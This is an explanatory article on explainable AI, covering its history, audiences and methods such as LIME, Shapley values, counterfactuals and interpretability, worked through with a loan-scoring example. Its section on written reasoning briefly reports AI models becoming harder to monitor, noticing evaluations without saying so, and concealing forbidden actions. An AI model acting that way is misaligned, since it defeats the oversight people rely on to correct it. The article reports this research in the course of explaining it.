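# Explainable AI, and why people may need to know an algorithm is present before it can be explained to them

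## What is explainable AI, and who are the explanations for?

Explainable AI (XAI) is the research field that develops and tests ways of making the outputs of AI systems understandable to people. An output may be a credit score, a medical diagnosis or a fraud warning about a payment. In *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2025) define an explanation as an account of why or how a system produced a specific output from a specific input. Software developers want such explanations so they can find faults. Doctors and loan officers want them so they can decide how far to rely on a recommendation, and patients and loan applicants may want grounds for an appeal.

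### Algorithms, models and black boxes

An algorithm is a defined procedure that a computer follows to turn inputs into an output. A programmer can write the procedure by hand, as when a tax office codes the formula for a housing tax, or a computer can derive it from data. A model is the function that an AI system applies to an input to get a prediction or score. For most current models, a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the function until its outputs fit a large set of past examples. A bank might train a model on the records of earlier borrowers to estimate a borrower's chance of default from their income, debts and years in employment.

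People seldom deal with a model on its own. An automated decision system is software that makes a decision about people or helps a person make one, and it usually combines a model with other parts. Martens and colleagues mention additional models that predict different things, logic that connects predictions to actions, and business rules such as blacklists. A bank's software may turn down an applicant because the model's score fell below a cut-off, or because the applicant's name is on a list that the model never processed. An explanation of the model would not cover the second reason.

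A "black box" is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe while they cannot see, or cannot follow, what happens in between. The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three causes of this opacity:

- **Secrecy.** A company or public body withholds the workings of its system, perhaps to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming it.
- **Lack of technical training.** Reading code is a specialist skill, so a bank that published its code would leave most of its customers no wiser.
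- **The complexity of learned models.** A model may combine so many inputs in so many ways that even its developers, with full access, cannot follow how it reaches a result.

Each cause calls for a different remedy. A disclosure law can overcome secrecy but does nothing about complexity, and a technique for simplifying a complex model is useless to an outsider if the owner hides both the model and its outputs. Most XAI research addresses complexity. Pégny (2020), in *The Relations Between Pedagogical and Scientific Explanations of Algorithms*, objects that this focus makes machine learning look like the only kind of software that needs explaining. He studied algorithms in the French administration, including those used to calculate the housing tax and allocate donor hearts, and found that even very simple algorithms were difficult to explain to lay people, so a formula that no computer scientist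 would call opaque can still confuse a taxpayer.

### From MYCIN to machine learning

Work on explainable AI began before the field had that name. In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and their treatment. It was an expert system, meaning it applied rules its builders had collected from human specialists. Under one rule, if an organism was round and gram-negative (a result of a standard laboratory stain), there was strongly suggestive evidence that it was *Neisseria*. The rule had a weight of 0.8, where 1 meant certainty.

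MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, a chapter from a 1984 book on the project, Edward Shortliffe had added a command, RULE, that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. At its weekly meetings, the team realised that showing the same rule in English would give doctors a partial justification for the program's questions. Over the next two years, Randall Davis turned RULE into WHY and added a second command, HOW.

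*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, reproduces a consultation in which the program asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY, and the program displays the rule it is trying to apply, beginning with three facts already established about the organism: its stain, its shape and its use of oxygen. Under the rule, if those facts hold and the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence that the organism belongs to a certain family of bacteria. When the doctor types WHY again, the program gives the higher-level goal of finding the family, which is to identify the organism. The doctor can type HOW to see the grounds for a fact. When the doctor asks how the program established the result of the stain, it replies that the doctor supplied it.

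Two features of the design made this possible. The program recorded every goal it pursued and every rule it tried in a tree, and the two commands moved up and down that tree. The rules combined elements from a library of only 60, each with a template for putting it into English, so the doctor read a translation of the same rule the program used. Researchers would later call such explanations highly faithful, meaning that they accurately reflected what the system did.

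The explanations still fell short. The rules stated what followed from what but left out the underlying medical mechanism, a serious gap for students, who did not already know the rules. The program also treated every question as if it were the first, though its builders found that some simple questions could mean four or five different things depending on what the user knew and what had gone before. Even so, when the team later surveyed 200 physicians, good explanations ranked as the most important requirement for an acceptable computer consultant.

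Machine learning then replaced the readable rules. Researchers were trying to understand neural networks, the models behind most of today's AI, as early as the 1990s, but interest in explanation had slowed after the expert systems. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of social science research on how people explain things to each other, Miller (2018) describes a resurgence of interest after about three decades. He attributes it to evidence that people were rejecting AI applications because of ethical concerns and a lack of trust.

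The name caught on through DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, which announced a programme on explainable AI in 2016 and launched it in May 2017. Gunning and Aha, in *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, report that eleven teams developed new techniques and another studied the psychology of explanation. The agency preferred "explainable" to "interpretable" or "transparent" partly to signal its interest in psychology. It intended the explanations for end users who depend on the system's output. Gunning and Aha give the examples of an intelligence analyst who must decide which of the software's recommendations to pursue, and an operator who sends an autonomous vehicle on a mission.

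The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, adopted in 2016 and applicable since May 2018, added legal pressure by entitling people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. *What Do We Want From Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)?* (Langer, Oster and colleagues, 2021) collected more than 100 publications that called explainability indispensable for goals ranging from safety to user satisfaction. Most of these publications asserted the benefit without testing it.

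### "Interpretable" and "explainable"

Despite this growth, researchers have not settled on a shared vocabulary. Many call a model interpretable if it is simple enough for a person to follow directly, as a short list of rules is. They use "explainability" for models that are too complex to follow directly, so that a separate method has to produce an account afterwards, called a post-hoc explanation. Miller treats the two words as synonyms for how well a person could understand a decision in its context, and keeps "explanation" for the act of explaining the decision to somebody. Under DARPA's definition, an explainable system should give its reasons and also convey its strengths and weaknesses and how it will behave in future.

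Pégny finds a further ambiguity in how computer scientists use "explainability". The word can refer to the scientific problem of understanding how complex models behave, or to the teaching problem of making an outcome clear to a citizen or a policy-maker. He regards the two as ends of a spectrum, since a teacher needs some grasp of the science. But solving one problem does not guarantee solving the other, so a paper may report a more "explainable" model whose outcomes are no clearer to a citizen.

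### Who wants an explanation, and what for

Whether an explanation succeeds depends, then, on who receives it. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018) distinguishes six roles around a machine-learning system, and *Solving the Black Box Problem* (2019) applies them to a bank loan. The creators develop the system. Bank employees operate it or make decisions with its help. The applicant is the "decision-subject", while earlier borrowers, whose records went into the training data, are "data-subjects". Examiners, such as regulators, check the system against the law. Langer and colleagues use a somewhat different list, which adds the deployers who decide to bring a system into use. Put together, the main audiences and their purposes look like this:

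| Audience | In the case of a loan | What they want an explanation for |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | Engineers who train the scoring model | Finding errors, checking that the model works as intended, improving its accuracy |
| Operators | The loan officer who reads the score | Judging when to rely on the score and when to overrule it |
| Deployers | The managers who adopt the system | Getting staff to accept it, complying with the law |
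| Auditors and regulators | The bank's risk team, the financial supervisor | Testing for discrimination and instability, establishing who is accountable |
| Affected people | The applicant | Judging whether the decision was fair, contesting it, learning what to change |

A person's role is only a rough guide to what they need from an explanation. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) gives the example of a doctor with a tool that estimates patients' risks. The doctor wants an overview of how the tool works when it is new, and the reasons for a particular patient's estimate when seeing that patient. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), which derives its audiences from legal requirements, the affected parties include businesses and organisations that represent people's interests, such as workers' and consumers' groups, as well as individuals.

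The audiences can also want incompatible things. An applicant would like to know exactly what income would have been enough, but that figure may reveal a threshold the bank considers proprietary. A job candidate may ask why they scored low on a selection test, and Langer and colleagues point out that the answer could help later candidates game the test until it is worthless.

For much of the field's history, explanations mainly served developers. In *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed roughly fifty people from about thirty organisations and found that engineers were the main users of explanations, which they used to debug their models. One data scientist who did not yet use such a tool hoped to learn whether 5 inputs would work as well as 60. Of the eight deployments summarised in the study, five served engineers and the other three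 served loan officers, risk analysts and content moderators. None served the people whom the outputs concerned. The organisations had practical reasons for this, as some explanations took too long to compute, some could leak private data, and many conflicted with subject experts' beliefs. The interviews are several years old and most of the organisations behind the main findings belonged to a single partnership, so the proportions may well be different today.

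Early lists of audiences had a similar gap. *Stakeholders in Explainable AI* (2018) names developers, theorists, ethicists and users, and counts as users both the people who operate a system and anyone involved in a process it affects. This groups a loan officer, who wants to know whether to trust a score, with a refused applicant, who wants to know whether to challenge it.

Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024), in *Information That Matters*, interviewed 24 people to find out what those affected by an algorithm would ask about it. They recruited participants from a job agency and from an apartment complex where mostly retirees live. Each participant heard about either an algorithm that predicts job seekers' employment prospects or a health-monitoring wristband for the care of old people, and could question a researcher before deciding whether the system should be adopted. Those who thought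 the system risky asked what its owners intended by using it, while those who saw little risk were more interested in how it worked. Twenty-four interviews cannot establish how common either concern is, but they do show that some people want information that a list of influential inputs does not include, such as why an employment office wanted the algorithm.

Unlike many people in real life, these participants had been told about the system. A developer also knows which model needs explaining, but an applicant who receives a refusal letter from a bank may not know that a model was involved. Langer and colleagues observe that decisions about people are increasingly automated, "often without their knowing", yet in their account the whole process of explanation starts from what a person wants to know or achieve with regard to a system. An applicant who doesn't know about the model can still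 ask why the bank said no, but the question will be about a clerk's judgement or the bank's policy, and the bank can answer it without mentioning the model.

Burrell's three causes of opacity concern how a system works, but the applicant's difficulty comes earlier. The creators of the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, a set of materials for community groups, argued in 2019 that identifying an algorithm has to come before explaining it. Does a person need to know that an algorithm is present, and what part it plays in a decision, before anyone can explain it to them?

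## How do the main methods of explanation work?

Explanation methods differ in what they need as input as well as in what they return, and a case small enough to check by hand brings out both. Suppose a bank scores loan applications with one formula:

Score = 2 × income in £10,000s − 3 × missed payments

The bank approves a loan at a score of 4 or more. One applicant earns £30,000 and has missed one payment, so her score is 2 × 3 − 3 × 1 = 3, and the bank refuses her. Researchers built most explanation methods for models with thousands or billions of adjustable numbers. Nobody needs them for a formula with two, but a formula this small lets anyone check a method's output against what the formula does.

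### How surveys sort the methods

The bank's formula is interpretable by design because the weights 2 and −3 and the cut-off of 4 describe it completely. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) prefer such models wherever one is feasible. For many modern models, including the large language models used in chatbots, nobody knows how to build an interpretable equivalent, so post-hoc methods are often the only tools available.

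Methods also differ in scope. A local explanation covers one output, such as this applicant's score of 3, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all its inputs. A model-specific method relies on the internal structure of one type of model, while a model-agnostic method only needs to feed the model inputs and read its outputs.

Influential surveys of the field draw on these distinctions. Adadi and Berrada (2018) sorted methods by the complexity of the model, the scope of the explanation and the method's dependence on the type of model. Guidotti and colleagues (2018) sorted them by the problem to be solved: explaining a whole model, explaining one outcome, inspecting a model's properties or designing a transparent model from scratch. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2020) distinguished mainly between transparent models and post-hoc techniques. By 2022 there were so many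 competing schemes that Speith published a review of them.

Whether a method counts as an interpretable model or a post-hoc explanation depends partly on how it is used. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, is an interpretable model if a bank uses it to decide who gets a loan. If an analyst trains a tree to imitate a more complicated model, the tree is a post-hoc explanation of that model.

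Two simple global methods explain a model as a whole. A partial dependence plot (PDP) sets every applicant's income to the same figure, averages the resulting scores, and repeats this for other figures. For the invented bank, it gives a straight line that rises by 2 points for each extra £10,000. An individual conditional expectation (ICE) plot draws one line per applicant instead of the average, so it can show when a factor raises some people's scores and lowers others'. Here the lines would all be parallel. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, point out that both plots typically assume the inputs are independent. If people on high incomes seldom miss payments, part of the plot describes a combination of high income and missed payments that rarely occurs.

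### LIME: a simple model of one small region

A refused applicant has little use for an average over all applicants. LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, deals with one output at a time. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, started from the observation that a model too complicated to describe as a whole may behave simply in the neighbourhood of a single case. LIME explores that neighbourhood in four steps:

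1. It describes the case in terms a person can understand, for example by the presence or absence of each word in a document.
2. It creates many altered versions of the case, for example by deleting words at random.
3. It runs the original model on each altered version and records the output.
4. It fits a simple model to those outputs and gives most weight to the versions closest to the original case.

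The simple model, called a surrogate, is the explanation. Formally, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = the g in G that minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here x is the case, f is the original model and G is a family of simple models, such as linear ones. L measures how badly a candidate g imitates f near x. Ω(g) measures how complicated g is, for instance by the number of inputs it uses, so the formula trades accuracy against readability. For linear surrogates, Ribeiro and colleagues measure the mismatch as a weighted sum of squared errors over the altered versions:

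L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))², where πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

Here, z is an altered version of the original case in the form the model processes, and z′ is the same version in readable form. D is the distance from the original case, and σ, the width, controls how quickly the weight falls as that distance grows.

A loan application has no words to delete, so "absent" needs a meaning. One option is to replace the applicant's own value with that of a reference applicant, who earns £40,000 and has missed no payments. This gives four versions:

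| Income | Missed payments | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| £30,000 (her own) | 1 (her own) | 3 | Refuse |
| £40,000 | 1 (her own) | 5 | Approve |
| £30,000 (her own) | 0 | 6 | Approve |
| £40,000 | 0 | 8 | Approve |

A linear surrogate fits all four scores exactly. It starts at 8, then subtracts 2 for her own income and 3 for her own payment record. LIME's explanation is entirely correct in this case because the bank's formula is also linear.

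If the software returns only the decision, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, no linear surrogate fits the four values exactly. If LIME weights the versions equally, the best fit gives income and the missed payment −0.5 each. If σ is so small that the reference applicant counts for almost nothing, both figures approach −1. The bank's rule is the same in both cases and does not determine which value of σ is correct.

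This sensitivity is LIME's best-known weakness. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) showed that fitting the surrogate introduces several sources of uncertainty, which users cannot see if they are given only the final list of weights. On a scale from 1 to 5, Sovrano and colleagues give LIME the lowest mark for both stability and resistance to deliberate manipulation. These marks are expert judgements rather than measurements, which the team drafted with ChatGPT and then revised one by one against the literature. Ribeiro and colleagues themselves name two further limits. If the model is strongly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear surrogate, and some behaviour cannot be expressed in the chosen terms. For example, a model that classifies sepia-toned photographs as "retro" responds to the colour of the whole picture, which a list of important patches cannot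 convey.

LIME can still expose serious faults. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" and was right on 94% of test messages. For one message, the most influential words included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have no connection with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group. The classifier had learned to use a coincidence in the data, which could not be seen from its accuracy score.

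### Shapley values: dividing up the difference

LIME's weights depend on how the neighbourhood is defined. Shapley values replace that choice with a rule for sharing. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed the rule in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of a joint effort among its participants, and Lundberg and Lee's 2017 SHAP method made it popular in machine learning. There, the participants are the model's inputs, and the rule divides among them the difference between the model's output for a person and its output for a baseline.

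The loan applicant scores 3 and the £40,000 reference applicant scores 8, a gap of −5. The Shapley method explains this gap by starting with the reference applicant and changing one input at a time to the loan applicant's value. Changing income first lowers the score from 8 to 6, a step of −2, and then changing the payment record lowers it from 6 to 3, a step of −3. In the opposite order, the payment record lowers the score from 8 to 5, a step of −3, and income lowers it from 5 to 3, a step of −2. An input's Shapley value is its average step over all possible orders, so income contributes −2 and the missed payment −3.

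The general formula for an input i among n inputs is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. The term v(S) is the model's output when the inputs in S have the person's own values and the rest have baseline values. The second bracket is therefore the change in output when input i is added to S. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs, both shares are one half, and income's value is ½ × (6 − 8) + ½ × (3 − 5) = −2.

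The order in which the inputs changed did not affect their contributions to the loan score, because the formula adds its parts, but it does matter for the decision. The first input to change leaves the loan approved and the second turns approval into refusal, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a contribution of −½. The missed payment lowered the score 1.5 times as much as the low income did, but the two contributed equally to the refusal. Both comparisons are correct, so a customer who receives one of them should know whether it describes the score or the decision.

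The values always add up to the gap, and an input that never changes the output gets zero. These guarantees are a large part of the method's appeal. Sovrano and colleagues give exact Shapley values their highest scores for including what influences the output and leaving out what does not. But computing exact values takes four runs of the model for two inputs and more than a billion for thirty. Practical tools therefore estimate the values from a sample, which can make the explanation less faithful.

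The main weakness is that the contributions depend on the baseline. If the same applicant is compared with someone who earns £20,000 and has also missed one payment, who would score 1, her income contributes +2 and her missed payment nothing. Against an applicant who earns £30,000 and has a clean record, her income contributes nothing and her missed payment −3. Her low income counted against her in the original comparison, but it counts in her favour in the second and has no effect in the third, even though the model and her application are the same. In practice, software often uses an average over many past applicants instead of a single person, but somebody still has to choose the group.

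LIME and Shapley values are both feature attribution methods, which give each input a share of the credit or blame for the output. They remain popular with practitioners despite these problems, but neither shows the applicant what would have got her the loan.

### Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the answer

In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed counterfactual explanations, which they define as statements with two parts. The first is that the model returned score p because certain variables had the values v₁, v₂ and so on. The second is that it would have returned p′ if those variables had had the values v₁′, v₂′ and so on, with everything else constant. In their example, a lender refuses a loan to someone who earns £30,000 and tells them they would have got it with an income of £45,000.

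Many such statements are true of any refusal. An income of £1 million would also have secured the loan, but nobody would learn much from hearing it. Wachter and colleagues therefore look for the "closest possible world", a phrase from the philosophy of counterfactuals, by which they mean the smallest change that produces the desired outcome. For the invented bank, the search is for new values x′ that

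minimise d(x, x′), subject to 2 × income − 3 × missed payments ≥ 4

where x is the actual application and d measures the distance between the two. If only income may change, the answer is £35,000, since 2 × 3.5 − 3 = 4. If only the payment record may change, no missed payments would do, since 2 × 3 = 6.

Which of the two counterfactuals is closer depends on the units used to measure income. In units of £10,000, the income change is 0.5 and the payment change is 1, so the income change is smaller. In thousands of pounds, the income change is 5, so the payment change is smaller. The choice of units therefore decides which explanation the applicant receives, even though it has no bearing on creditworthiness. Wachter and colleagues accept that philosophers have never agreed on how to measure the distance between possible worlds. They suggest offering several varied counterfactuals instead of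 a single best one, and choosing them partly by what the person can change. A missed payment is in the past, so the statement about it may help the applicant dispute an error in her record, but it doesn't give her anything to change before she applies again.

The other weakness is the assumption that everything else stays constant. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £35,000 will also have spent less time with her current employer, and a bank that scores job stability might refuse her again. Counterfactuals can change several variables at once, which helps if the developer knows which ones move together in real life. The search for counterfactuals can also give inconsistent results. Sovrano and colleagues give DiCE, a widely used program that generates varied counterfactuals, their lowest mark for stability because it starts from random points and can settle on different answers.

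A counterfactual also describes only what the model would have returned, which may not reflect anything true about borrowers. Wachter and colleagues give the example of someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. The star sign explains the opinion but doesn't justify it. This limit is an advantage for their purposes, because they wanted explanations that help people understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time. They argued that none of these requires a company to reveal its system's internal logic.

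### Saliency maps: which parts of an image matter

The applicant already understands what income and missed payments mean, but an image classifier's inputs are pixels, and a list of 150,000 pixel weights would not help anyone. Saliency maps therefore display the weights as a heatmap over the picture.

Nguyen, Pham and Vo (2025), in *xAI-CV*, trace the technique to Simonyan and colleagues, who used the gradient of the classification score. A gradient measures how much an output changes when one input changes slightly. The gradient of the loan score is 2 for income and −3 for missed payments. These values are the same for every applicant, including those who have never missed a payment, so they don't show how much each input contributed to a particular result. A later technique, Integrated Gradients, averages the gradient along a path from a baseline to the actual input and multiplies the average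 by the difference between the two. For the applicant and the £40,000 baseline, this gives (3 − 4) × 2 = −2 for income and (1 − 0) × (−3) = −3 for the missed payment, the same figures as the Shapley values.

Maps made from raw gradients are noisy. SmoothGrad reduces the noise by averaging the maps from several slightly altered copies of the image. The popular Grad-CAM method works on a late layer of the network, where the numbers correspond to larger shapes and textures, rather than on individual pixels. Its heatmaps are easier to read but coarse.

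A clear heatmap may still have little to do with the model. Nguyen and colleagues report a test by Adebayo and colleagues, who replaced a network's learned weights with random ones. This erased what the network had learned, so a faithful explanation should have changed drastically, but many methods still produced similar heatmaps. In the bank example, this would be like replacing 2 and −3 with random numbers and finding that the method still attributed the decision more to the missed payment than to the income. Medical studies also give reason for caution. For example, saliency maps for a network that detects glaucoma in photographs of the eye differed significantly from the regions that eye specialists had marked.

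Researchers also test a map by corrupting the regions it ranks highest, one after another, and recording how far the classification score falls. A steep fall suggests that the network uses those regions. Researchers have no agreed standard for these tests, so two studies can rank the same methods differently.

### Concepts, chosen or discovered

Even an accurate heatmap shows only where in an image the model responded. A bright area over a chest X-ray does not show whether the model responded to an enlarged heart or to a pale patch of the image. Concept-based methods try to describe the model's processing in terms people already use.

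Concept bottleneck models are designed to work through concepts that people have defined in advance. The network first predicts these concepts, and a simpler model then computes the result from them alone. If the bank's software started from raw bank statements, one part would estimate the applicant's income and count her missed payments, and another would apply the scoring formula to those two numbers. A loan officer who discovered that the missed payment was the bank's mistake could change the count from 1 to 0, which would raise the score to 6. Few other methods let users both read and correct a model's intermediate steps.

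A concept's label may not match its content. Nguyen and colleagues cite research by Margeloiu and colleagues, who found that concept bottleneck models can use shortcuts in the data instead of the concepts' intended meaning. For example, the number labelled "missed payments" might also carry information about where a loan applicant shops. Labelling concepts across a large dataset is also costly, and restricting a model to a few concepts can reduce its accuracy.

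With large language models, nobody can list the relevant concepts beforehand, so researchers try to discover them. A language model represents each piece of text as activations, long lists of numbers that change from one layer of the network to the next. One of these numbers, called a neuron, often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls the most famous case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was "superposition", the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons stores several concepts across the same neurons.

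A sparse autoencoder is a second model that researchers train to undo this mixing. It converts the activations h into a much longer list of features a, most of which are zero at any moment, and then tries to rebuild h from them:

a = ReLU(W × h + b), ĥ = V × a + c

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W, b, V and c to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ × (sum of the values in a)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, the second penalises using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then label each feature by examining the texts that activate it most strongly. If the bank had a language model read the whole loan file, one feature might become active wherever the file mentioned a late payment.

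Training a sparse autoencoder does not guarantee that its features are the ones the language model uses. *Sparse Coding*, an entry in an online review of AI safety research, lists a critique titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. If two runs on the same data divide the activations into different features, at least some of those features come from the autoencoder rather than the language model.

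### Reverse-engineering a language model

Finding features is one step in a larger effort called mechanistic interpretability. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, the pseudonymous testingthewaters (2026) quotes the definition by Elhage and colleagues, who compare it to a programmer turning compiled software back into readable source code. For the bank, it would mean starting from the scoring program's machine code and locating the multiplication by 2, the multiplication by −3 and the comparison with 4.

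To explain a language model's answer, researchers typically split its activations into features, trace how the features influence one another, and then intervene by suppressing or amplifying a feature to see whether the answer changes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a set of preliminary results from the developer of the Claude models, shows why the intervention is necessary. When the model was asked the colour of grass, two active features both seemed to represent "green", judging by the texts that activated them and the words they promoted. Suppressing one changed the answer to "Red", but suppressing the other had no effect.

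The feature that had looked inactive served a different function, connecting to later features that produce colour codes for web pages. When the researchers asked for the code for green, suppressing this feature changed the answer to the code for blue. Labels based on a feature's appearance had missed this distinction.

To find out how common the problem is, the team assembled ten groups of three to five lookalike features. In each group, only one feature affected the answer to a given question. The team asked the model Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the candidates and scored its rankings on a scale where 0 means the right feature always came first and guessing would average 0.5. Given the texts that most activate each feature, the model scored 0.457, hardly better than chance. Adding the later features that each candidate influences improved the score to 0.381, and also adding the words each candidate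 promotes improved it to 0.355. Ten groups are a small test, but the result suggests that a plausible label is weak evidence of what a feature does.

Some researchers now doubt that the extra layer of features is necessary. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, argued in October 2026 that the field had misread its early evidence for superposition. Much of that evidence came from the image model InceptionV1, where almost no neuron in the last layer was easy to interpret. After ordinary improvements to the architecture, with the same size and training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret. He extends the claim to language models and presents the whole argument as a working hypothesis. As testingthewaters notes, nobody outside the leading companies can check whether the findings hold for those companies' unpublished designs.

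Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, used single neurons in models with public weights to detect harmful text. The neurons generally did better than a keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. This is a respectable result given that the neurons need no additional training, but it falls well short of fully explaining a model.

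### A model's written reasoning

Reading a language model's intermediate reasoning seems to be an easier way to find out how it reached its answer. Many current models write out this reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving the final answer. If the bank replaced its formula with such a model, the model might write, in language the applicant could follow, that her income is modest, that she has missed a payment, and that the risk is therefore too high.

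However, the text is itself an output of the model, which calculates its decision in its activations. The model could write the same sentences even if the applicant's postcode had changed the decision. It can also reach the right answer while writing very little. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) at the UK government's AI Security Institute, in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, find that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening, some faster than expected.

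This trend is one reason for a change of direction at Anthropic. In the update, dated 3 December 2026, Lindsey explains that his team used to concentrate on fully understanding how neural networks work, and now gives more weight to research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team also needs to investigate incidents, since Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to conceal forbidden actions. Google DeepMind had already made a similar change. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Smith and colleagues described their team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems where they could measure progress.

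Some newer tools translate activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The descriptions became more informative as training went on. In tests before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they helped to reveal cases in which the model had registered that it was being evaluated but did not mention it. Training rewards accurate reconstruction but does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers confirmed their findings by other means.

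Another tool, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, improved it by grouping similar activations and mostly discarding the groups that gave poor readings. The new version more reliably picks up intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. Anthropic already runs some monitors based on tools that put activations into words, though Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

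### What every method takes as given

The methods place very different demands on the person who wants the explanation. The algorithm that Ribeiro and colleagues print for LIME begins with a list of requirements, and the first item is the classifier. Something similar stands at the start of every other method:

| Method | What the user must already have |
|---|---|
| Interpretable model | The model itself, in readable form |
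| PDP and ICE | A model to run, and a set of cases to run it on |
| LIME | A model to run on altered versions of the case |
| Shapley values | A model to run, and a baseline |
| Counterfactual explanation | A model to run, and a measure of distance |
| Gradient-based saliency map | Access to the network's internal calculations |
| Concept bottleneck model | A model built around named concepts |
| Sparse autoencoders, mechanistic interpretability | The model's activations, and usually its weights |
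| Written reasoning | The text, and the knowledge of which model wrote it |

Counterfactual explanations do not require opening the black box, but somebody has to know which box to ask about. The refused applicant has only a letter from the bank. Even if the bank let her submit the four versions of her application and told her the scores, she would receive 3, 5, 6 and 8, and LIME would correctly return −2 for income and −3 for the missed payment. A clerk following a rule book would have given her the same four scores. The counterfactual would also be the same, because an income of £35,000 reverses the refusal whether software or the clerk applies the rule. An explanation that fits the results perfectly is therefore not evidence that a computer produced them.

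The reverse error is to explain a decision with a model that played no part in it. A bank may own a scoring model but leave certain applications to its staff. If an analyst later runs the model on an application that staff refused without it, every method in the table that suits the model will still produce an explanation of the score, with weights or a counterfactual. Access to the model's weights would not reveal the mistake, because they are the same whether or not the bank used the model that day. Only a record of how the bank handled the application, or somebody who knows, can establish whether the refusal came from the model.

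## What does Miller's account say people want from an explanation?

The methods in the previous section return weights, thresholds and heatmaps, and mostly their inventors decided for themselves that these would count as explanations. Miller objected to this habit in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, first circulated in 2017 and published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2019. He thought that anyone designing explanations for people should start from the decades of research by philosophers and psychologists on how people explain things to one another. He surveyed more than 250 publications. His subject is everyday explanation, which covers why one particular thing happened, such as the refusal of a single loan, rather than scientific explanation, which covers why such things happen in general.

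Miller warned that most of his fellow AI researchers were building explanations for themselves, according to the abstract of a talk in OzCHI's *Interaction Design for Explainable AI* (2018), the papers of an Australian workshop. His well-known complaint borrows its title from Alan Cooper's *The Inmates Are Running the Asylum*, which blamed badly designed software on programmers who make the design decisions and end up designing for themselves. Miller's evidence was a small sample of XAI papers, which typically did not cite or build on social science research about explanation. Later experience in medicine fits his criticism. According to *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (2025), clinicians often prefer different explanations than developers do, and LIME's output may confuse some clinicians even if developers find it straightforward.

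Miller thinks much XAI research stops at causal attribution, which means working out what caused an outcome. Explaining the outcome to someone also requires choosing which causes to mention and communicating them.

### "Why P rather than Q?"

People who ask why something happened usually have in mind something else they expected. Miller gives the example "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" The questioner may wonder why she did not leave it closed, why she did not open the window instead, or why Michael did not open the door. "Because she was hot" explains why she did not leave the door closed, but not why she opened it rather than turning on the air conditioning, because someone who is hot might do either.

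The philosopher Peter Lipton called what happened the "fact" and the expected alternative the "foil". A foil is a different outcome, whereas the counterfactual explanations described earlier change the inputs. Under Lipton's "difference condition", a good answer cites a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the history of the contrasting case.

Suppose the refused applicant learns that the bank approved a colleague with the same income and no missed payments, and she asks why. Her income and the cut-off score both contributed to her refusal, but they were the same for the colleague, so they cannot explain the different decisions. The missed payment is the whole answer because it is the only difference between the two applicants. A complete explanation would need both inputs, both weights and the cut-off. Lipton argued that contrastive explanations are easier to give because the explainer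 need not know every cause.

The difference condition also suggests how to choose the baseline for Shapley values. If the applicant's foil is her colleague, the right baseline is the colleague's file. Using an average over past applicants would instead explain why her result differs from the average applicant's.

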